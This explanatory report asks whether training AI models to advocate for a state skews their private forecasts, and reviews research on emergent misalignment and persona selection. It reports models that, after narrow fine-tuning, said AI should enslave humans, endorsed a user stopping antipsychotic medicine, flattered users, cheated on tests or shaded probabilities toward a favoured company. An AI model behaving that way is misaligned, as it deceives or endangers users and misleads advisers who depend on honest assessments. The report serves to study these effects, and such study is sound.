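# Whether training AI models for persuasive national advocacy degrades their honest assessments

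## The question, its terms and how drift would show

A large language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text and writes replies to users. A government can use one model both to argue its case to foreign audiences and to assess the strength of that case for its own officials. Suppose a foreign ministry claims an island that a neighbouring state also claims. The ministry trains a model on its speeches, legal briefs and newspaper articles, then uses it to defend the claim to foreign journalists. A year later, the neighbour proposes taking the dispute to the International Court of Justice, and the ministry's lawyers ask the same model for a private assessment of how the court would probably rule. If the claim really has a 60% chance of success but the model's estimate is 80%, the ministry may refuse a settlement that it ought to accept.

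The ministry gave its model *advocacy training*, which is further training on one-sided persuasive text or with a reward for changing an audience's mind. Its lawyers want an *assessment*, an answer to a question about what is true or likely when the model has no side to argue. *Drift* is a change in a model's assessments that comes from advocacy training and not from new evidence. If the ministry's briefs include a genuine treaty that is new to the model and supports the claim, a somewhat higher estimate is ordinary learning rather than drift.

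### How a model becomes an advocate

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. The ministry would supply questions and the replies it wants, and training would adjust the model's weights (the numbers inside it that determine its output) to make replies of that kind more probable. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, shifted the political slant of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with only 50 to 200 examples.

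In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own replies, a person or a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a model trained for advocacy, the natural score is how far the replies move readers towards the ministry's view, which does not measure whether the replies are true.

Both methods can store their result in an *adapter*, a small set of added weights that an operator can switch on or off. The original weights don't change, so when the adapter is off, the ministry has exactly the model it started with.

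A *system prompt* is a set of instructions placed before a conversation, such as an order to speak for the ministry and defend the claim. It can assign the model a role while it remains in place, but it doesn't change the model's weights.

The *persona* is the character whose speech the model produces, such as an ambassador, a sceptical judge or a history teacher. A system prompt can set a model's persona for one conversation, and fine-tuning can make one persona the default.

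Researchers already combine these tools to make models more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) started from a small open model that other developers had altered so that it seldom refused a request. They fine-tuned it with adapters, first on conspiracy websites and then on persuasive arguments, and finished with preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments. Then 835 people in the United States read texts on ten political issues, some from these models and some from GPT-4 or a neutral source. Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments moved readers 0.30 standard deviations more than the conspiracy stage alone, and the last stage added almost nothing. The experiment measured readers' attitudes. It did not test how the model itself would now answer a plain question about, say, the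 cost of banning fossil fuels, which is what matters to the ministry's lawyers.

### Three changes that the debate runs together

People who worry about advocate models tend to have one of three things in mind, and evidence about one is often weak evidence about another.

The most visible problem is a false statement in the advocacy itself. For example, the model might tell a journalist that no foreign ship reached the island before 1900, when one landed in 1887. This wrongs the journalist and may embarrass the ministry, but it does not show that the model's honest assessments have changed. A barrister can overstate a case in court and still tell the client in private that it is weak.

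A model's *stated belief* is what it says is true when someone asks it directly, without the advocate's instructions, whether a foreign ship landed before 1900 or how the court would rule. The term doesn't imply that the model has an inner life. If the model said before advocacy training that a foreign ship landed in 1887 and denies it afterwards, its stated belief has changed.

The change can also affect the model's internal representation of what is true. Researchers can test for this with a *truth probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict, from the model's internal activity as it processes a sentence, whether the model represents that sentence as true. A probe might classify the sentence about the 1887 landing as true before the training and false afterward.

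An assessment counts as degraded only if the model's frank answer or its internal representation has changed. If only the frank answer has changed, the correct information is still in the model, and a better prompt or some further training may bring it out. Rewording the question is unlikely to help if the representation itself has changed. The lawyers would get the same bad advice in either case, so the frank answer is the first thing to measure.

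### Scoring a frank forecast

Researchers can count errors on questions with a known answer, such as the date of a landing. A question about a future court ruling calls for a probability, which has to be scored differently.

*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answers turn out right. A forecaster is well calibrated at the 70% level, for example, if events they call about 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

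The *Brier score* is the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome. It is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all the questions, where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes that a forecaster who wants the best score has an incentive to give the probability he or she really holds. For example, if an event has a 60% chance, the expected score for answering *p* is 0.6(1 − *p*)² + 0.4*p*², which is smallest at *p* = 0.6.

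Suppose the ministry puts ten questions to its model before and after advocacy training. Each is about an outcome that would favour the state, such as the court accepting jurisdiction or an arbitration panel awarding it a fishing ground. Six of the ten outcomes happen. The numbers are invented.

| Answer to all ten questions | Six that come true | Four that do not | Brier score | Mean of forecast minus outcome |
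|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, before training | 6 × 0.4² = 0.96 | 4 × 0.6² = 1.44 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 80%, after training | 6 × 0.2² = 0.24 | 4 × 0.8² = 2.56 | 0.28 | +0.20 |
| 40%, the opposite mistake | 6 × 0.6² = 2.16 | 4 × 0.4² = 0.64 | 0.28 | −0.20 |

Advocacy training has raised the Brier score from 0.24 to 0.28, which is worse than answering 50% to every question. The bottom row shows the direction of the error, which the Brier score leaves out because it squares each error. A model that had become too pessimistic about its own side could also score 0.28, so a test for drift has to report the signed error too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports it, along with the Brier score and calibration, for three ordinary models on 568 resolved questions. All three overestimated the probability that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. A positive error on the ministry's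 ten questions could therefore predate the advocacy training.

Even a change in the signed error has two possible explanations. The model may have tilted towards home, or advocacy training may have made it overconfident about everything, since persuasive text seldom includes expressions of doubt. *Matched questions*, which cover the same kinds of event, of similar likelihood, in disputes between other states, can separate the two. If the model's answers have risen from 60% to 80% on home questions but stayed at 60% on matched ones, the error is a tilt towards home. If they have risen to 80% on both, the model is overconfident in general. Questions about disputes that the home state will probably lose also help. Where the sound answer is 30%, an overconfident model gives a lower figure, perhaps 15%, while a model that tilts towards home gives a higher one.

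The matching must also cover base rates, meaning how often such events occur. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that Brier scores are not comparable between question sets with different base rates. A forecaster who always gives the base rate scores 0.25 on even-odds questions and 0.0475 on events that happen 5% of the time, with no difference in skill. The paper also points out that such a forecaster can look good if judged on calibration alone. The invented model, for example, was perfectly calibrated when it answered 60% to every question, but its answers did not distinguish the ministry's strong claims from its weak ones.

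Ten questions would also be far too few. Even if a forecaster correctly gave each of ten events an 80% chance, six or fewer would happen about one time in eight. A serious test would need hundreds of questions, all about events after the model's training data ends, because otherwise the model might remember the results.

An easier check does not require known outcomes. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asked sixteen models for the probability that something would succeed and, separately, that it would fail. The two answers should add up to 100%, but for every model they did not, and the average totals ranged from about 92% to about 117%. Cho and Koshiyama read a total above 100% as optimism, but it could also come from a model that overrates whichever outcome the question names. The useful sign for the ministry is how both answers move, because a bias towards the home country should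 raise the probability of "the court accepts our claim" and lower that of "the court rejects it". A model can also pass the check and still be wrong, since answers of 80% and 20% add up to 100% but may both be 20 points out.

### What to compare the advocate with

Models lean for or against particular states before any ministry trains them. Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, tested four models against 722 records of the United Nations Security Council. Among other things, they asked how each permanent member would vote on a draft resolution and compared the answers with the real votes. Across the tests, the models placed the United States, Britain and France further to the supportive side than the reference baselines did, and China and Russia further to the opposing side. A single measurement taken after advocacy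 training therefore shows very little, and it must be compared with one from the same model before training. Because of these existing leanings, drift can also occur without damage. If a model began with a lean against the ministry's state, training it to favour that state might at first cancel the lean and improve the forecasts.

Inferring the direction of a tilt from a model's nationality would be just as risky. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) compared versions of one Google model that developers had fine-tuned for Ukrainian and for Russian users. They asked each version to divide 100% between two readings of Ukrainian history, one of them the Kremlin's. The Ukrainian-oriented model showed the weakest resistance to Russian disinformation when the questions came in Russian, and the Russian-oriented one rejected it most strongly. Neither had been trained for advocacy, so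 the result is weak evidence of how far drift would go, but it shows that a model's leaning has to be measured.

The before and after questions should also be in the same language. In *It's the humans, not the data* (2026), changing the language of the prompt changed how much models favoured particular countries, sometimes in an unexpected direction. The Chinese model Baichuan, for example, became mildly less favourable to China when the prompts were in Chinese.

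The same applies to the documents the model can retrieve. Many deployed models look things up before they answer, and Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found that feeding a model a country's state media moved its answers on territorial disputes towards that country's claims, most of all when the articles were in English and meant for foreigners. The experiment didn't change the model's weights. If the ministry's analysts use a search tool that returns the ministry's own press releases, they could see a bias that looks just like drift but doesn't come from training.

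Comparing the advocate with its earlier self is still not enough, because almost any fine-tuning can shift a model. Graham and colleagues trained versions of GPT-4.1 on right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to economics questions. The versions trained on balanced answers also ended up to the right of the original model. If the experiment had included only the right-leaning version, its whole shift would have looked like an effect of the slanted text. Forecasting scores can shift in a similar way. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), training the small model Phi-4 on its own forecasts improved its Brier score from 0.221 to 0.200, but a control model trained on randomised labels reached 0.214. Training on labels that carried no information thus produced a third of the apparent gain, although the margins of error for the control and the original model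 overlap.

The advocate should therefore be compared with a second model, made by fine-tuning the same starting model with the same procedure on neutral text of the same length and style. Style has to match because tone can cause some of the change. When Graham and colleagues rewrote their slanted answers in the usual chatbot manner and kept the content, the political shift became weaker. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) shows how to separate the effect of tone from that of training itself. Training on warm rewrites of a set of conversations made models substantially less accurate, while cold rewrites of the same conversations mostly did little harm, with changes in error rates ranging from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 13. For the ministry, the best neutral text would cover the same island and cite the same treaties in an equally confident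 voice, without taking sides. Both models would then see any genuine evidence in the ministry's briefs, and the remaining difference between them would be much closer to pure drift.

With both models and both sets of questions in hand, the sum is short:

drift towards home = (advocate − control on home questions) − (advocate − control on matched questions)

Suppose the advocate averages 80% on the home questions and the control averages 65%, a gap of 15 points. On the matched questions they average 62% and 61%, a gap of 1 point. Drift towards home is the difference between the two gaps, 14 points. If the advocate averaged 60% on the home questions before training, a simple before-and-after comparison would have put the drift at 20 points.

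Lost ability can also be mistaken for bias. Heavy fine-tuning can make a model worse at everything, and a model that can no longer follow a legal argument will forecast badly even if it isn't biased. The same problem arises in research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples produces broad harmful behaviour. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) address it by comparing each fine-tuned model with its original and, for nearly all their training sets, with a control trained on the same prompts with harmless answers. They also measure general capability and coherence separately. The ministry could likewise measure general ability by adding some law and history questions unrelated to any state's interests.

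### The missing experiment

A university group could do all of this, yet searches of research preprints up to December 2026 found no experiment in which a model was trained to advocate for a state and then scored on its frank forecasts. This report therefore has to extrapolate from less direct evidence.

The closest test is in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* by Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026). They gave the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 extra training on Chinese news scripted by the state. After only 6,400 articles, its answers to questions in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. As the question requires, they also trained separate control copies on unscripted articles from state-controlled media, matched by topic and date, and on a random sample of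 Chinese web pages. Those copies also became more favourable to the government, but less so. Asked directly whether China is an autocracy, for example, the original model said it is, while the model trained on scripted news said it is a democracy.

This is good evidence that one-sided text from a state can change a model's frank answers. But the study measured which of two answers was more favourable to the government, and the more favourable answer may be more or less accurate. None of the questions asked for a probability that could later be checked against events. The training also differed somewhat from the ministry's. It used news articles in bulk, with no audience to persuade and no instruction to argue, on an old model that had seen little Chinese before.

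A second experiment gives weak evidence for the opposite conclusion. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a small open model on rules that told it both to favour America and to be honest. After training, it lied on factual questions about as often as before. The explicit honesty rule may have kept that rate steady, and the main tests include no forecasts either.

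Each experiment covers a different part of the ministry's case. Dalmiere and colleagues trained for persuasion but did not examine the model's own assessments. Waight and colleagues used a state's text and frank questions but had no outcomes to score the answers against. Predicting what would happen to the ministry's model today means guessing how such findings combine.

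## The view that advocacy training spreads into assessment

Training a model on a narrow behaviour often changes how it behaves in areas the training didn't cover. People who expect drift argue that a model trained to advocate for the ministry's claim to an island will also favour the ministry when its lawyers ask for a frank estimate. Nobody has run that experiment, so they argue by analogy, starting with a dramatic effect of training on bad code and then turning to cases more like diplomacy.

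### Emergent misalignment

The dramatic effect is emergent misalignment, which researchers described in a February 2025 preprint and later in the journal *Nature*. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected, but it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it offered dangerous advice to users who had not asked for it. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

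Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user's message openly asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent behind the replies matters as well as their content. Flaws look malicious when they are hidden from the user, but not when the user has asked for them.

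The effect is less consistent than these rates suggest. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the 20% came from eight questions the researchers had picked for their interesting answers. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then trained twelve open models, each twice, on secure and on insecure code. Only two, both with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned both times. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) adds that small features of the training data can distort the results. A few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but most of the apparent cure came from a difference in reply length.

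The ministry has no plans to train its model on sabotage, and it should worry most about the finding on truthfulness. Schreiber and Goldstein also gave their models TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether a model repeats common human falsehoods. Truthfulness fell significantly in 13 of their training runs, while only 7 showed significant misalignment on a broad test. The loss of truthfulness also correlated more strongly with learning of the coding task (0.62 on average) than broad misalignment did (0.07). In two runs, truthfulness began to fall before the model had learned 6% of the task.

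Only 5 of the 15 affected cases showed both problems. Therefore, if the ministry checks its advocate for hostile or dangerous answers and finds none, it has learned little about whether the answers are still true.

### Which questions suffer most

Emergent misalignment affects some questions much more than others. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) took 822 questions from real chatbot conversations and measured how close each was to the training data in the original model's internal activity. After training, the models gave the most harmful answers to the nearest questions. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and training set, while the original models showed almost no correlation. The rate of misaligned answers also fell by about half on average when Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical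 advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, and kept the content the same.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's internal activity on a question before the training partly predicts how much harm the training will do on that question, explaining 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that how often a trained trait appears on new topics often rises steadily with how often it appears on the training topic.

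This pattern is bad for the ministry because its lawyers want to know how a court would rule on the island, and few questions are closer to the subject of its briefs. If biased answers spread the way harmful ones do, the model's prediction of the ruling would become less accurate well before its views on monetary policy did.

The form of the training text may matter too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026) searched a million web documents for the passages most closely tied to misaligned behaviour and found stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on questions and answers derived from those documents reliably misaligned a model, but fine-tuning on the documents themselves did not. By analogy, the ministry takes a greater risk if it rewrites its speeches as replies to journalists than if it trains on the speeches as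 they stand. Training on plain documents still carries some risk, since Waight and colleagues changed a model's frank answers about China using only news articles.

### Opinions that no one would call misconduct

Training on harmless text can also cause misalignment. In *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misalignment, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) were misaligned after fine-tuning on unusual but harmless tastes in art and music. Some of that may be a general effect of fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues saw some broad misalignment even after training on the most popular human answers from a chemistry forum, though less than after training on the most unpopular ones.

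Political opinion is closer to the ministry's work. Graham and colleagues built right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced sets of economics answers, each with 200 dry, academic and factually defensible answers. They used keyword filters and a manual review to keep out other subjects. After training GPT-4.1 on one set, they asked it about subjects absent from that set, such as criminal justice, the environment, medicine and holiday plans. A second model scored the political lean of each answer, and they measured the shift as the average score after training minus the average before.

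The model trained on right-leaning economics moved to the right on most subjects, and the one trained on left-leaning economics moved to the left. When asked open questions, such as what it thought about a particular group of people, the right-leaning model gave extreme answers 28% of the time, while the original model never did. The training text did not discuss such groups.

Graham and colleagues tested other explanations for the shift. Answers to questions with no political content, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, hardly changed. A multiple-choice version, which needed no second model to score it, showed the same pattern, so the scorer's own politics did not cause the shift. Neither did a general loss of ability, since scores on a mathematics test stayed within one percentage point of the original model's. The shift was smaller in Google's open model Gemma 3, and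 it weakened when the researchers mixed an equal amount of ordinary assistant data into the training data. The left-leaning model then kept about half of its shift, while the right-leaning one remained significantly shifted on only two of ten subjects.

They also checked whether the examples have the same effect without training. They put five of the training answers in the original GPT-4.1's system prompt as examples of how to respond, a technique called few-shot prompting. On new economics questions, this reproduced most of the shift from training. On other subjects the shift was smaller than after training, and on most of them the right-leaning examples had little effect. Briefs in a prompt might likewise make a model argue well about the island while leaving its other views mostly unchanged, whereas training on the same briefs would move those views further.

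Changing language would not let the ministry avoid such a shift. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, used English party manifestos to train two models towards the left or the right. The models' opinions in German, French, Spanish and Italian moved almost as much as those in English. A model trained in English to advocate to foreign journalists might also be biased when it answers the ministry's own lawyers in their language, at least if that language is a Western European one.

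Fine-tuning can change a model's answers to many political questions without moving them consistently left or right. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter model on about a hundred one-line exchanges each, in which the model named its favourite sports team. One copy always chose teams from the American South, and the other always chose teams from coastal states. Terry expected the southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal, and fixed nine political questions in advance to test this. Instead, both copies moved away from the original model on many of the questions, but they resembled each other and did not lean clearly left or right.

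Some of that movement was probably noise. When asked to explain a rating, the copies sometimes contradicted themselves or produced nonsense, such as a remark about taco ingredients in defence of a rating on abortion. Similar noise in the ministry's model would raise the Brier score but could leave the average signed error near zero, so the lawyers would get worse advice without any bias towards the home country.

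### Selective but true

The closest parallel to a government brief is another of Graham and colleagues' training sets, which consists of 50 pieces of advice and sales copy for food supplements. Every claim had research behind it, and every dose was within the studied range. The text was one-sided only in its emphasis. Each answer used the confident style of the supplement trade and ended by urging the reader to buy. A careful ministry would write about its island in much the same way, citing real treaties and dates but saying little about the other side's evidence.

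Graham and colleagues then tested the model on messages from users with dangerous delusions and scored how firmly it pushed back, on a scale from 0 to 1. The original GPT-4.1 scored 0.74, and the model trained on the supplement copy scored 0.59. In one exchange, the trained model approved of a user's decision to stop taking antipsychotic medicine, although the user was also reporting delusions of grandeur. Training on fifty truthful sales pitches had made the model less willing to tell people they were wrong, and that willingness is a large part of what the ministry's lawyers need from an adviser.

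The promotional voice, rather than the selective emphasis, could account for the whole fall. Graham and colleagues also trained a model on accurate food-safety advice, rewritten in the voice of a wellness magazine with the content unchanged. Its score fell to 0.58, almost the same as after training on the supplement copy. After training on false food-safety advice, the score was 0.10. The study did not test a balanced version of the supplement copy in the same voice, so the cause remains unclear. This is some help to the ministry, because tone is easier to change than content, but a brief without its persuasive voice may persuade fewer readers.

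The test is also limited because it measured how the model responded to users who had already stated a false belief. A model that gives in to such users can still forecast well when nobody hints at the answer they want. Government lawyers do sometimes hint, though, and if they asked the model to confirm that the claim is strong, that would resemble the delusion test more than a neutral request for a probability.

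### Beliefs that the training text leaves unstated

Persuasive text also carries its author's outlook, even when that outlook is unstated. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model absorbs it. They used a theory from psychotherapy that a single belief about oneself, such as being incapable, shapes how a person reacts to all sorts of events. For each of six such beliefs, they wrote roughly 340 short reactions to everyday situations, such as a late bus, and almost never named the belief. They trained a separate adapter on each set, in ten open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.

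After training, the models answered a questionnaire written by clinicians, with six replies to each question, one for each belief. On the parts that asked for something other than an immediate reaction, such as why an event had happened, the share of answers expressing the trained belief rose from about 17% to between 31% and 41%. Training on neutral reactions to the same events did not have this effect.

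The beliefs also changed how the models answered factual questions. Some models were trained on the reactions of someone who feels incapable, and others on the reactions of someone who feels capable. Both versions answered about the same number of questions correctly when "I don't know" was not an option. When it was, Wu and colleagues found that the "incapable" models chose it between 2.7 and 5.6 times as often as the "capable" ones, even on questions both could answer correctly. They compared the two versions with each other and not with the untrained model, so part of the gap may exist because the "capable" models seldom chose "I don't know".

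The models still had the knowledge, but a trained belief affected whether they gave the answer. An advocate model might similarly have the information that the island claim is weak but leave it out when asked for a frank answer. Training on confident briefs could also make a model express doubt too rarely, although Wu and colleagues did not train on arguments.

They did test whether it matters whose words the model is trained on. They presented the same sentences in four forms: the model's replies, the thoughts of a person called Sam, entries in the model's diary of thoughts, and examples on a therapy worksheet. The table gives the average gain for the trained belief, in percentage points.

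| Presentation in training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Sam's thoughts | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| The model's own diary | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| Worksheet examples | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

Attributing the words to Sam removed only about a fifth to a quarter of the effect, and even the worksheet left more than half. The diary entries were in the first person but had less influence than Sam's thoughts, so grammar alone does not explain the differences. Wu and colleagues think the important thing is whether the model produces the sentences as its own replies.

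The shift in beliefs also partly persisted when the role changed. During training, the system prompt described an ordinary person talking to a counsellor. With a standard assistant prompt or no prompt, the shift was 44% to 88% of its original size. The ministry's plan depends on a similar change, from ambassador to adviser, and this result suggests that a new system prompt would remove only part of the effect of training.

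### Training text as evidence about its author

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation for many of these results. A language model first learns to predict text by many different writers and characters, which enables it to produce many personas. Later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. On this account, each further training example is evidence about the assistant's character, and to interpret it one asks, "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" People who hide flaws in code are more likely than others to wish harm, so training on code with hidden flaws makes a malicious assistant more probable. If the user asked for the flaws, the code is not evidence of malice.

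The idea can be written as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

p(persona | text) ∝ p(text | persona) × p(persona)

On the right, p(persona) is a persona's weight before training, and p(text | persona) is how likely that persona would be to write the training text. The persona's weight after training is the product of the two, rescaled so that the weights of all personas add up to 1.

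Suppose three personas could have written the ministry's briefs: a sincere nationalist who believes every word, a hired advocate who argues the case but knows its weaknesses, and a neutral assistant who rarely writes anything so one-sided. The nationalist starts with more weight than the advocate because the internet contains more sincere patriots than professional advocates. All the numbers are invented.

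| Persona | Weight before training | Likelihood of the briefs | Weight after the briefs | Likelihood of frank assessments | Weight after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere nationalist | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Hired advocate | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.8 | 0.47 |
| Neutral assistant | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.35 |

Multiplying the nationalist's weight of 0.3 by 0.8 gives 0.24. The same calculation gives 0.08 for the advocate and 0.06 for the assistant. The three products add up to 0.38, so the nationalist's new weight is 0.24 ÷ 0.38, or about 0.63. If the nationalist would put the chance of winning in court at 90% and the other two would put it at 60%, a model that answers with the weighted average would move from 69% to 79%.

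More briefs would not lower it. The nationalist and the advocate are equally likely to write them, so the nationalist stays three times as probable as the advocate however many the ministry adds, and only the neutral assistant becomes less probable. To change that ratio, the ministry needs text that only one of the two would write. In the last two columns, it adds some candid internal assessments of the claim's weaknesses, which a hired advocate would readily write and a sincere nationalist would not. The nationalist's weight falls to 0.18 and the model's answer falls to 65%.

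Fine-tuning adjusts weights in small steps, and nobody has shown that it performs this calculation. But there is some evidence of a similar process. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) examined a model before fine-tuning and found that four unrelated kinds of bad training data shared a small set of internal directions. Blocking those directions during fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, and adding them to the model without fine-tuning produced it. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects made the misalignment worse, as one would expect if each subject were further evidence about the same author.

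*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) offers more speculative support, based on how a model processes text without further training. Under a plain prompt, the model gave low probability to the opening words of text written in a role other than the assistant, then predicted the next few dozen words better, as if it were revising a guess about the speaker. The muted effect of an assistant tone in Graham and colleagues' experiment is also consistent with this. A partisan professor's prose gives stronger clues about its author than the same content in the usual chatbot style, which looks more like the existing assistant.

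On the persona account, a model might infer a nationalist author, but it could in principle learn to favour the ministry only when journalists ask. Soligo, Turner and colleagues studied whether models learn broad or narrow lessons in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026). As Zhang and colleagues report the result, broad misalignment was much easier for a model to learn than misalignment confined to the training subject, on measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this by varying how fast a model learned from risky financial advice. No schedule produced a model that fitted the training data as well and behaved clearly better elsewhere. By analogy, "favour our state" would be easier to learn than "favour our state in public and be impartial in private", but no experiment has compared the two.

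Other researchers doubt the persona account. Li and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with models that were only told to be evil in a system prompt. In the prompted models, harmfulness was not consistently linked to distance from the training data, so fine-tuning does not simply replace one character with another. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training may also damage a model's ability to keep its personas distinct. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the persona account does not predict how coherent the new character will be, which Terry's muddled sports fans illustrate. Domingues and colleagues observe that supporters of each explanation have tested it with their own data, models and methods, so the results cannot yet show which is right.

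The explanations predict different errors in the ministry's model. If training selects a nationalist persona, the model should favour its own country on everything a nationalist cares about, including trade and history. If the effect depends on closeness to the training data, the bias should be strongest on questions about the island and weaker on less related topics. If the personas blur together, the model's private advice should start to sound like its press releases. Any of these would make the lawyers' estimate of the island case less reliable.

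### From the model's own voice to an assigned brief

Most of this evidence comes from models trained to present bad conduct, opinions or feelings as their own. The ministry could instead put an open assignment in every training example, such as "Write the strongest case for our claim." In the invented example, that instruction makes a neutral assistant likely to write the briefs too. If its likelihood of writing them rises from 0.1 to 0.8, all three personas are equally likely to write them, so the weights stay at 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 and the model does not drift. Similarly, Betley and colleagues trained a real model on insecure code that was openly requested, and it did not become broadly misaligned. This is the most serious objection to the view that advocacy training spreads into assessment, and studies of models playing assigned roles bear on it directly.

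Advocacy trained under an assigned role may still spread beyond that role. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained 120 models to flatter users, cheat on programming tests, reason briefly or mention goblins, under fifteen different system prompts. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its usual state. The further a prompt moved it, the more closely the trained habit stayed tied to that prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 in one model family and 0.59 in another. Habits learned under "You are a helpful assistant" could spread widely. The role of a polite, fluent and well-informed government spokesperson may be fairly close to that of a helpful assistant, so it might confine advocacy poorly.

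A model's earlier training also affects how far new habits spread. When Zhao and colleagues first trained a model on one habit with no system prompt, habits it later learned under particular prompts spread more widely. If a ministry had already fine-tuned its model on house style without a system prompt, later advocacy training could spread further into the model's assessments.

Instructing a model to act against its training is also only a partial remedy. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model, without a system prompt, to accept harmful requests, then used a system prompt to tell it to refuse them. It still accepted 26% of them, whereas the original model under the same prompt accepted none. Similarly, telling a model trained for advocacy to be frank could reduce its bias without removing all of it.

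Political views on crime or abortion also have no agreed right answer, and none of these experiments asked for a probability that events could later prove wrong. Qureshi reports a case closer to forecasting in a summary of an interview with Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors. Anthropic's model Claude gave lower odds that the AI investment bubble would burst if the user mentioned perhaps investing in Anthropic, while mentioning Google or OpenAI had no such effect. The case did not involve advocacy training, so it does not show drift, but it suggests that an apparent loyalty can change a model's probability estimate without any sign to the user.

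The size of the ministry's model may add to the risk. Betley and colleagues found almost no emergent misalignment in the weaker models they tested and the most in GPT-4.1, the most capable. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between a model's size and how misaligned it became, and the truthfulness of larger models also fell further after training on reckless medical advice. Most of the experiments on attribution and assigned roles used models with 4 to 9 billion weights. If susceptibility to bias grows with size in the same way, those experiments understate the danger to a government that uses a much larger model. But a larger model may also be better at telling an assigned argument from a sincere one, and nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

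## The view that a model can argue a side without believing it

A chatbot that has written an essay arguing that the Earth is flat will normally still answer correctly when asked in a new conversation what shape the Earth is. People who think the ministry can safely train an advocate start from this ability. They argue that a language model learns to write insincere speech before anyone fine-tunes it, because people in its training text often say things they don't believe.

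In an example from Marks and colleagues' account of persona selection, Linda asks her former coworker David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and David gives her a lukewarm reference. A model can continue this story well only if it keeps David's private aims separate from what he tells other people. A press officer defending a weak claim to an island is a similar character, and training a model to write better lines for him need not change the model's own estimate of how strong the claim is.

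This view has two forms. According to the first, the model keeps a stable internal representation of the truth, and a role changes only what it writes. The ministry's lawyers could then in principle recover an honest estimate even from a model in the middle of a speech. According to the second, the model has no single set of beliefs, so its answer depends on which persona is answering. The lawyers would then have to make sure that persona is not the advocate.

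### How a truth probe works

To find out whether a stable truth survives under a role, researchers need a measure that doesn't rely on what the model writes. Truth probes are the usual choice. As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers (successive stages of calculation) produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers record the activations for hundreds of statements that they know to be true or false, such as "Paris is the capital city of France" and "Paris is the capital city of Germany". They then fit a simple formula:

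score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*

Here the *a*s are the activations at the end of the statement. Researchers fit the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that true statements score high and false ones score low. If the formula also sorts new statements correctly, the activations must contain something that correlates with truth. The weights define what researchers call a truth direction in the space of possible activations.

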